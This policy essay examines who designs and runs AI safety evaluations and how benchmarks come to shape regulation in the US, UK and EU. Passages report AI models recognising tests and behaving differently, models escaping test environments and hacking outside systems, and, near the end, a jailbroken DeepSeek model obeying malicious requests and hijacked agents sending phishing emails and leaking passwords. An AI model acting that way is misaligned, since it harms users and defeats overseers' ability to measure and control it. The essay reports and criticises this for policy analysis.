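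Outsiders can't check much of this testing. The group Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which CAISSI oversees, includes staff from several departments. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, the group had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

The centre also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure that the US dominates international standards. These duties don't make its measurements wrong, but a Chinese developer with a poor result would have good reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

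#### How DualChem divides the work

DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, shows how a government and a company can share the job of setting a test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, chemistry. Experts prepared 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They were typically about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

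The government picked the danger and Scale produced the tasks, but nobody has announced the other two choices described earlier, the threshold and the consequence. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Although that division is sensible on paper, an official who sets a threshold on this test will rely on Scale's judgement about what to ask and what counts as a correct answer.

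It is also unclear who paid. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement. Under US law, a federal laboratory in such an agreement can give its partner staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so Scale probably covered its own costs. Scale sells services to AI developers, and one developer, Meta, bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025.

NIST also influences tests that other people write. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened a draft guide to uplift studies for public comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses instead of "AI". Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (July 2026) reports on another NIST scheme, which grades models on data available only through the scheme.

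#### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department. It writes its own tests and runs them on frontier models, sometimes before release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a launch, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

The institute's widest influence may come from Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It is one of the main frameworks that researchers and companies use, and it comes with ready-made versions of many benchmarks. A team that uses those versions as they are also adopts the institute's decisions about prompts and scoring, which can change a safety result considerably.

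The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps to enforce the AI Act, so it has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it buys in much of its testing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. The work included modelling and evaluating risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The contractors who design these tests could gain a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice, even though the Commission makes the final decision.

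### Whose questions the popular tests ask

Popular benchmarks come from a small group of institutions. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) covers the papers behind 30 tests of question answering and reading comprehension. The researchers chose the tests by counting citations and mentions in reports on 40 leading models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, co-authored 13 of the papers, and researchers at the nearby University of Washington co-authored 8. Some papers may count towards both figures.

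Much less is known about the people who wrote or labelled the questions. Half of the benchmarks used workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Human annotators worked on 29 of the 30 benchmarks, but the papers for 17 of those gave no demographic information about them, and none reported age, gender or ethnicity. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English.

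Kraft and colleagues also analysed the content of 20 of the datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56 per cent of the locations they identified were in the United States and 9 per cent in the United Kingdom. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. A model could do well on these tests while knowing little about most of the world.

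The study could not show that the authors' backgrounds caused the skew. Wikipedia, which many of the benchmarks drew on, has similar gaps, and BoolQ's questions came from Google searches. The sample dates from September 2024 and leaves out newer tests of coding and dangerous capabilities. Concentration also appears outside question answering. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset use recorded on Papers with Code, a site that tracked machine-learning research.

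### How much of the reporting comes from developers

Two large studies have counted who publishes results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

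The gap is real but probably smaller than the difference between those averages. A developer scored zero on any topic it didn't mention, but an outside study that ignored a topic would rarely have entered the sample, because the researchers found these studies largely by searching for evaluations of each topic. They also left out joint reports with the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, because those mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons. The study therefore provides little evidence about the tests most likely to trigger a company's safeguards.

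It gives better evidence on why developers leave things out. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it. One company interviewee said firms didn't want to look bad, and another said companies often run evaluations only if they help sales or regulation requires them. Outsiders can't always supply the missing information, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or what it paid the people who labelled its data.

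*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader count, covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of combinations involving agent benchmarks and 12.5 per cent of those involving general benchmarks, but 0.8 per cent of those involving safety benchmarks.

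The collection draws heavily on leaderboards and on software that outside researchers use, and it can't include tests that developers keep private, so it doesn't show that outsiders do more than 99 per cent of all safety testing. It is better evidence that hardly anyone repeats a published test. Different organisations' scores could be compared in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. Some of those differences will have innocent causes, such as different prompts. But among the 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, so a reader often couldn't tell whether a difference had an innocent cause.

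### How a test becomes dominant without a decision

SWE-bench began as a research project and became an industry benchmark. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023. Each task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model in the original paper solved about 2 per cent of the 2,294 tasks, which left companies plenty of room to report improvements.

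In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin, reporting a score of 13.86 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. The launch got wide press coverage. That August OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after 93 software developers had checked for faulty ones. In October Anthropic featured its score on the new version in a model announcement. By then a rival that left out its score would have faced questions.

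Companies reported SWE-bench scores voluntarily, each for its own reason. Each report made the test more useful to the next company, because a score means more when there are others to compare it with. The scores also gave journalists a simple way to describe progress. Branford and Kraft list praise, downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for leading such a ranking.

Reviewers at machine-learning conferences often expect papers on new methods to report results on familiar benchmarks, so researchers reuse the tests from earlier papers. Conferences also accept papers that introduce benchmarks, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, created a separate track for them in 2021. Acceptance means that reviewers thought a test would be useful to researchers, but they weren't deciding whether a regulator should rely on it.

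Press coverage can also give a score a meaning its authors never established. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, which encouraged readers to treat the result as evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job.

Once a test is established, people may keep using it because changing would make new results hard to compare with old ones. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which checks whether a model produces hateful or abusive text. It relies on Google's scoring service, Perspective, which is due to close. Researchers came to treat Perspective's scores as the accepted measure of toxicity despite its known biases, and Google can end the service without consulting them.

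Safety tests may become dominant less easily than capability tests. A record coding score helps sell a model, while a good safety score gets less attention and a bad one is embarrassing. One of the benchmark makers interviewed by Li and colleagues complained that a good or bad result on a safety benchmark had no clear consequences. Another hoped such tests could be used to hold developers accountable, but had often found existing ones inadequate.

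The EU AI Act leaves the choice of tests open, so a developer can most easily defend a test that its competitors and many researchers already use. A test that spread through announcements and citations could therefore become the usual way to comply with the law.

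## Two criticisms of governing by benchmark

Critics object to using AI tests as regulation on two grounds. Some say the people who write the tests are making public rules without answering to the public. Others say the scores are too unreliable to carry legal weight, whoever produces them. A person can hold both views, but they lead to different reforms.

### The standards metaphor

Abdu and Jacobs, at the University of Michigan, make the most detailed case about accountability. They begin by asking why companies follow technical standards when most are voluntary. A standards body relies partly on its authors' expertise and partly on agreement, because manufacturers, buyers, regulators and others with a stake can object before the text is final.

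Companies and officials often describe AI evaluations as if they were standards. When the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, for example, it put "standards" in the name of a body whose central work was evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs call this the "standards metaphor" and think it makes a test look neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone.

Most AI tests have not been through anything like a standards procedure. A company or research team can write and release a benchmark without consulting the people it should protect or addressing the authors' conflicts of interest. Because there is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, a developer can also pick the one that favors its interests.

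The last step in the argument is that when a test counts as a standard, the people who wrote it look qualified to set standards, and authority shifts to them. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI's safety page, which in 2025 presented the company as a leader on child safety, bias and elections. Each of those subjects has its own specialists and a long political history. A company that publishes tests on all three can come to look like an authority on them, at the expense of regulators and of experts in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection.

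The evidence for this is mainly statements by companies and officials. It shows that they talk about tests as standards, but not that a regulator ever gave way because of it. One example is also weaker than Abdu and Jacobs suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AI testing was far less developed than testing for cars and aircraft, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation, but Amodei wanted the research so that a testing and auditing regime would work, and he recommended such a regime in the same testimony.

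This transfer of authority can also happen without the metaphor. Ignacio Cofone describes a simpler way in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, 2026). A law requires a system to be accurate or fair, but nobody specifies how accurate or how fair. The company has to write something in its compliance documents, so it chooses a figure and a way of measuring it. When a dispute reaches court, those documents may be the only detailed account of what the law requires.

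Cofone cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can go wrong without an outside measure. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate that could have forced a correction. Dutch officials ignored other warnings, so a published limit might not have been enough, but the families could have cited it.

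Public bodies can write such measures. In 1978 US agencies issued guidelines on when a hiring test looks discriminatory, including a rule of thumb that compares pass rates. If 50 per cent of men pass and 35 per cent of women do, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. This is below the guidelines' four-fifths mark, so the employer should expect questions. Such rules can become outdated. The agencies had paper-and-pencil tests in mind, and Cofone notes that neither Congress nor the federal employment regulator has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools.

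### Benchmarking as structural injustice

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who loses from the way AI testing works now. They use the theory of Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher who distinguished oppression from domination. Oppression limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, while domination shuts them out of decisions. Young described five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking:

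- Exploitation: researchers everywhere work to raise scores on public tests, and well-funded companies are best placed to turn the gains into products.
- Marginalisation: researchers who cannot afford enough computing power, or who work on languages that popular tests leave out, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: people who use a model have to take its scores on trust, because they cannot audit or contest them.
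- Cultural imperialism: one group's idea of a correct or offensive answer becomes the measure for everyone.

A test can become dominant through the ordinary choices of reviewers, researchers and journalists, without bad intentions on anyone's part. Young called harm that arises in this way structural injustice. Another philosopher, Maeve McKeown, calls a structural injustice "avoidable" if powerful people could change it but do not, and gives homelessness in a rich country as one example. Branford and Kraft put benchmarking in the same category because the largest AI companies could change how the field tests its models but benefit from not doing so.

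"Oppression" is a strong word for what happens to a researcher whose work on a minority language gets few citations. Branford and Kraft expect that objection and answer that the harms form a pattern. They have good evidence that a few institutions write the popular tests, but their account of the consequences is more speculative. They argue, plausibly, that developers have little reason to pay for data about Eastern or Southern regions if no prominent test rewards it, but they do not measure the effect.

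They also leave out domination for lack of space, although domination, Young's term for exclusion from decisions, is the part of her theory most relevant to regulation. They therefore develop their case about researchers more fully than their case about the public.

They propose that regulators require evaluation that is tied to a particular place and use, happens repeatedly, and gives the people affected a venue to challenge the results. They do not think existing crowd-based methods are enough. Voting sites such as Arena, for instance, give the public no chance to deliberate, and companies use the votes to improve their products.

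This could work well in a welfare office, for example. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) takes its criteria for testing AI agents from research on public administration, where the standard is that a government office should be politically neutral, transparent and impersonal. Claimants and case workers could say a lot about whether a system meets that standard in their own town.

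Local evaluation is less suited to the virology example. A pathogen would spread beyond the town that approved the model, and a public hearing on the exact questions could help someone who wanted to misuse the answers. People at a hearing could still consider how much risk to accept.

### Formal standard-setting in practice

One criticism is that tests skip the procedures of a standards body. The EU has tried using those procedures, and its experience is discouraging.

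In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would spell out the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They missed a deadline of August 2025. That October their boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active in the work. This may well have saved time, but it narrowed participation, and broad participation gives a standard much of its authority.

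The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission must check it against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is listed, the law presumes that a company following it complies. The EU has meanwhile amended the Act, which will not take full effect until 2028, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes.

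Industry also has a large role. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the campaign group's figures for the joint committee developing the standards. Of its 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Formal procedure has therefore not kept companies and consultancies from forming a majority, though the figures do not show whose arguments prevailed, and engineers from industry have knowledge the committee needs.

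Outsiders have had trouble following the standards bodies' work. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November to ensure that these bodies develop AI standards more transparently. Standards bodies also usually sell the finished texts, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

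Technical committees may be the wrong bodies to settle some questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded from interviews and an analysis of EU policy that the standards were unlikely to resolve the hard legal and political questions in the Act's requirements. The EU could intervene more, but Hennessy warns in *European standardization in flux* that this might damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting.

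Abdu and Jacobs concede much of this. They note that powerful companies have promoted complicated standards to keep competitors out, and have influenced standards committees and the research behind standards. They say that making evaluations more like standards would not solve the problem, because the resemblance would strengthen the tests' unearned authority. They want tests to be based on goals agreed beforehand, with procedures that represent the public interest throughout. The European record is a strong argument against handing AI tests to an existing standards committee and expecting accountability to follow, but it is a weaker argument against their proposal.

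Speed is a more serious difficulty for them. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between June and November 2026, and a 90-day consultation would have taken more than half of that time. But a regulator would not have to consult on everything again for each new model. In the virology example, it could spend a year deciding which danger matters, how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one, and what should happen at the threshold. Engineers could then replace the test questions every month. The pace of AI is a good reason to leave those questions to specialists, but it does not justify letting developers decide how much risk other people should bear.

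### The crash-test argument

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that better procedures would not help if the test could not support the conclusion drawn from it. They compare AI tests with crash tests for cars.

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 60. Engineers can say so without running the second test because they have a causal theory of how speed, mass and the car's structure affect the force on the passengers. They use the same theory to predict from laboratory results what will happen on the road.

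Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. A model decides using billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of a request determine the answer. It can also do well on a test by using a "shortcut", a pattern in the questions that has nothing to do with the task. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee how the model will handle a request that differs even slightly from the test, and a law that relies on passes will certify some unsafe systems.

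They tried to show this with AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 5,694 harmful requests based on government rules and company policies. They took 160 requests and wrote each in 20 ways, changing features such as the wording of the instruction, punctuation and capital letters, but not the harmful content. They gave every version to 11 open models, most of them small, and used another model to grade the 35,200 responses.

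For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst of the 20 wordings, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. On 160 requests, a 5-point gap is equivalent to 8 refusals becoming harmful answers. That could decide whether a model meets a 90 per cent pass mark like China's.

The experiment is good evidence that testing with one wording is not enough. It is weaker evidence about current frontier models, since the models tested were small and are now old. The gap between the best and worst of 20 results also looks larger than the typical difference between two of them. And testers can vary the wording of a request, as Stanovsky and colleagues did, so this particular weakness is fairly easy to fix.

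Their deeper claim, that a test needs a causal theory, is too strong. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown it helped. Similarly, a hospital could test a model on a random sample of its own recent cases and estimate how often the model will be wrong next month, as long as neither the patients nor the model changes much.

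A causal theory does not solve every problem in car testing either. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits an obstacle. Of the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three were rated acceptable or better. Engineers understood the physics well, but many manufacturers had not designed for that crash.

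The argument is much stronger where real requests do not resemble the sample. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a score of 60 per cent on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on similar questions, but real tasks do not come from a question set. Attackers also look for unusual requests that work. The crash-test argument is therefore a strong objection to using a pass to rule out misuse, and a weaker objection to using one to estimate routine errors in a stable setting.

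#### Two tiers without benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort uses of AI, instead of models, into two tiers:

| | High-risk uses | Lower-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Medical diagnosis, legal decisions, self-driving vehicles | Summaries, image generation, content recommendations |
| Main requirement | A human must take part in the decision | The provider must give clear warnings or safety information |
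| Checks | Audits of what the system does in real use | None specified beyond the warnings |

The second tier is modeled on a 1960 US law that requires warning labels on hazardous household products. An advantage of the scheme is that officials would only have to judge how much harm a mistake could do in a given use, without having to understand each new model.

The human in the first tier has to be able to catch mistakes, but people who see a system get 99 answers right tend to approve the hundredth without much thought. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this and call for research on interfaces that keep the expert from approving answers automatically.

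General-purpose models fit the scheme badly, because the same chatbot may summarise a report and, minutes later, answer a question about chest pain. Neither tier would do much about someone who wants to cause harm, since that person will ignore a warning label and won't want to be supervised. An audit of real use could also come too late for the dangers that prompted the virology test. The proposal works best for systems that an organisation deploys for a known purpose, which are the ones that Article 15 of the EU AI Act mostly covers.

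### The measurement trap

A test that predicts behaviour well may stop doing so once people have a reason to score highly, as when schools teach to the test. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this "measurement trap" because developers organise much of their work around the scores and can train a model directly towards them.

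The claim that models absorb the lessons of a test while they are taking it is overstated. In an ordinary test, the numbers a model learned in training stay fixed. The adaptation usually comes afterwards, when a developer trains the next version on similar tasks. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is a separate problem. Both can raise the score without changing the risk.

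Gasser and colleagues think the usual response, writing a harder test, is necessary but insufficient because the new test will also become less reliable over time. They would give every major test a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. They would also have regulators keep several measures that can contradict one another, instead of combining results into a single score. A hiring system, for instance, might need separate figures for accuracy, equality of selection rates between groups, and how well it performs on applicants unlike those in its data.

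They also propose that some bodies concentrate on checking the tests. Their example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror of the wrong shape. The contractor had measured the mirror very carefully, but with a faulty instrument, and there was no effective independent check.

Gasser and colleagues call measurement "inherently unstable" but not useless, and they don't want to abandon it. They are closer to regulators than to Stanovsky and colleagues. A law could follow their advice and still attach consequences to a score, as long as someone had to renew the test.

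### Showing danger and showing safety

Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model gives even one harmful answer during a test, the tester knows that it can. But suppose the model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in the test. If real requests were a random sample of the same kind, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that the model gives a harmful answer less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. (After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) A service that received a million such requests might still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers.

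Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, say that a test can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. They cite an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 per cent of one type of software flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

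This asymmetry is a reason to reject the claim that scores should carry no legal weight. A bad result can justify restricting a model even if a good result can't justify declaring it safe. The experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues is itself an example. They used a benchmark to find harmful behaviour, and their evidence is persuasive because the models gave the harmful answers.

A bad result still needs interpretation. *The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a model that is only a look-up table. It might answer every dangerous question in a test correctly and be unable to answer any other. Real models are not look-up tables, but they can memorise answers from their training data. The test shows only that the model succeeded on the test's own tasks. Inferring real danger from that success also needs an argument, though usually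 a shorter one than inferring safety from failure.

How reassuring a good result is depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart explain that to rule out misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model. They could be if they had a version without safety training and could train it further on dangerous tasks, while keeping attackers from doing the same. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. It also doesn't help much against a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

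Thresholds make the asymmetry awkward for lawmakers. A rule that adds safeguards only when a model scores above 40 relies on the test both to reveal danger and to show that a model scoring 39 is safe without them. A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring some protections whatever the score and using the test only to add more.

Developers have relied heavily on low scores in the past. In early 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments", which treat a model as safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, would fail within a year. His prediction was roughly right for cybersecurity, where OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but less so for biology, where Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below its higher threshold.

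### Stating and justifying the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) takes a position between trusting a passed test and ignoring it. It proposes that developers who rely on a test should publish the assumptions that connect it to safety, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts.

The logic is simple. A developer reasons that any model able to cause the harm would also succeed at the test, that this model failed the test, and that it therefore cannot cause the harm. The conclusion follows only if the first statement is true, and the test cannot establish that. For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart divide the missing support into three assumptions, which a developer using the virology test would have to defend:

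1. The testers have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm, including by helping experts as well as novices.
2. Nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless it could also answer these laboratory questions.
3. The testers got the best performance out of the model that a determined user could.

Developers who want to predict the next model's abilities must also assume that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to notice and act. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions of this kind and think nobody can currently justify several of them.

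Disclosure of this sort would fill a gap. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, particularly for biological and cyber risks. An outside biologist could do little with a score of 38 per cent but could say a lot about whether the second assumption in the list is true.

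Other researchers want similar disclosure for different reasons. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, compares a bare benchmark score to a clinical measurement published without data on the instrument. It calls for evidence that different markers agree, that simulated conditions resemble real ones, and that the chosen metric is appropriate. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarking and concluded that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they test. They work at the Commission's research centre but wrote in a personal capacity.

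Barnett and Thiergart's full proposal is stricter than its disclosure requirement suggests. They would let regulators halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. Since they believe that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about models acting on their own, a strict regulator who agreed with them would have to stop frontier development now. A legislature could require disclosure without giving regulators the power to halt development. Developers might then produce pages of standard wording, but critics would at least have specific claims to challenge.

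Somebody would also have to decide whether a justification was good enough. If the developer chose the reviewers, the same accountability problem would apply to them.

### Where the criticisms conflict

Both groups of critics would reject the common arrangement in which a developer chooses a test, passes it and cites the result. They would disagree about letting a public body take over the test.

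Suppose an agency adopts the virology test after a year of hearings, publishes its reasons for a threshold of 40, and gives companies and the public a right of appeal. Abdu and Jacobs would have much of what they asked for, but Stanovsky and colleagues would have more to worry about than before. A model that scores 38 would now have the government's approval, even though the hearings could not make it safe.

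If the agency instead dropped the test and relied on human oversight, warning labels and audits of real use, it would remove the false assurance but also a published threshold that people could challenge. Doctors, officials and companies would make more decisions case by case, and patients or campaign groups might find those decisions harder to see and dispute. Branford and Kraft would welcome the attention to local use, but only if the people affected had a say in it.

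The criticisms also conflict over timing. Reaching public agreement is slow, as the EU's standards show, but Gasser and colleagues want tests to expire unless someone revalidates them. If a committee takes three years to agree on a set of questions, developers may have trained their models on similar questions before the test has legal force.

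## Three proposals for who should run the tests

Someone has to test each new model, however a government answers the critics. The main candidates are the company that built it, a government institute, and a private firm working under a state licence. By autumn 2026, all three arrangements existed in the United States, at least on paper.

### Developers

A developer can test a model while it is still training, compare it with versions that have had no safety training, and read logs of how people use it. An outside tester often gets only a few weeks with a nearly finished model. If the developer finds a fault, it can retrain the model, whereas an outsider can only report the fault. Few people are skilled at getting a model to do its best on a dangerous task, and many of them work for developers.

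These are good reasons for developers to do much of the testing under any system. It is harder to show that governments can leave testing to developers, with no supervision except what the developers arrange themselves.

That is roughly what the White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four "layers of controls and audits":

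1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
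4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time and promised to follow them either way.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60 on the virology test should trigger extra safeguards, and the trigger works. The auditor could give the control a clean report even if most biologists would have set the threshold at 40. The accord does not require anyone outside the company to choose the tests or judge whether a threshold is too high.

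Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not explain who qualifies to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the most serious risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the accord.

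Nobody is responsible for enforcing the accord. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a signatory that falsely told customers it had kept its commitments, because US law bans deceptive business practices. But the commitments are so loosely worded that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them.

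The signatories disagree on how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

#### The conflict of interest

A developer loses money when its own test delays a launch, and the results may also embarrass it. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, which counts in their favour.

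But on the day of the signing, Basu writes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI had staff with the expertise and access to see the danger, but no one who could make the executives act on the warnings.

Defenders of self-policing can answer that the fourth layer addresses this problem, because a board committee would hear from the auditors directly. They can also point to commercial pressure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the White House meeting that "Safety is how trust is earned", and a company will lose customers if its models break into their computers.

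That reply is fairly good for harms that fall on customers, but much weaker for a pathogen, which would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developer. Directors generally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, although Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a public purpose. A board committee is better than none, but it can't be expected to give risks to strangers the right weight when nobody outside the company can penalize the company for harming them.

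### Government institutes

A government does not need to sell the model, and it knows things that developers don't. OpenAI makes this case in a blueprint for a federal framework, which lists capabilities that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

Those capabilities would improve the virology test. The engineers who wrote it had to guess what stops a novice from making a weapon, while an intelligence agency may know what has stopped real groups. A government can also hold questions and answers that would be dangerous to publish.

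The other argument for a public institute is that a legislature can tell it what to test, make it explain its choices and let companies challenge them in court. The US has so far used little of this power. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, works through voluntary agreements, and the June 2026 executive order creates no right of appeal. American testers therefore have access to government secrets but face little of the oversight that usually comes with government power.

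Even people who praise the administration's efforts on AI have objected to the secrecy, for example in a coalition letter to Trump that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 9 September.

Public institutes may also depend on the companies more than their name suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating several of the dangers the framework covers, including loss of control and cyber capability. Under the framework, the US centre would develop the methods later, together with the firms it would be evaluating. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the firms have the models, but a developer that helps write the government's test regains some of the control that government testing was supposed to remove.

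#### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments have their own interests, including the success of their country's companies. The best-known example is the evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that the US centre published on 30 September 2025 under its earlier name, CAISI. Two months earlier, Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, including how closely they followed the Communist Party's talking points.

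CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, CAISI could run its own copies without sending test questions to the company.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap in safety was wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away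 users' passwords.

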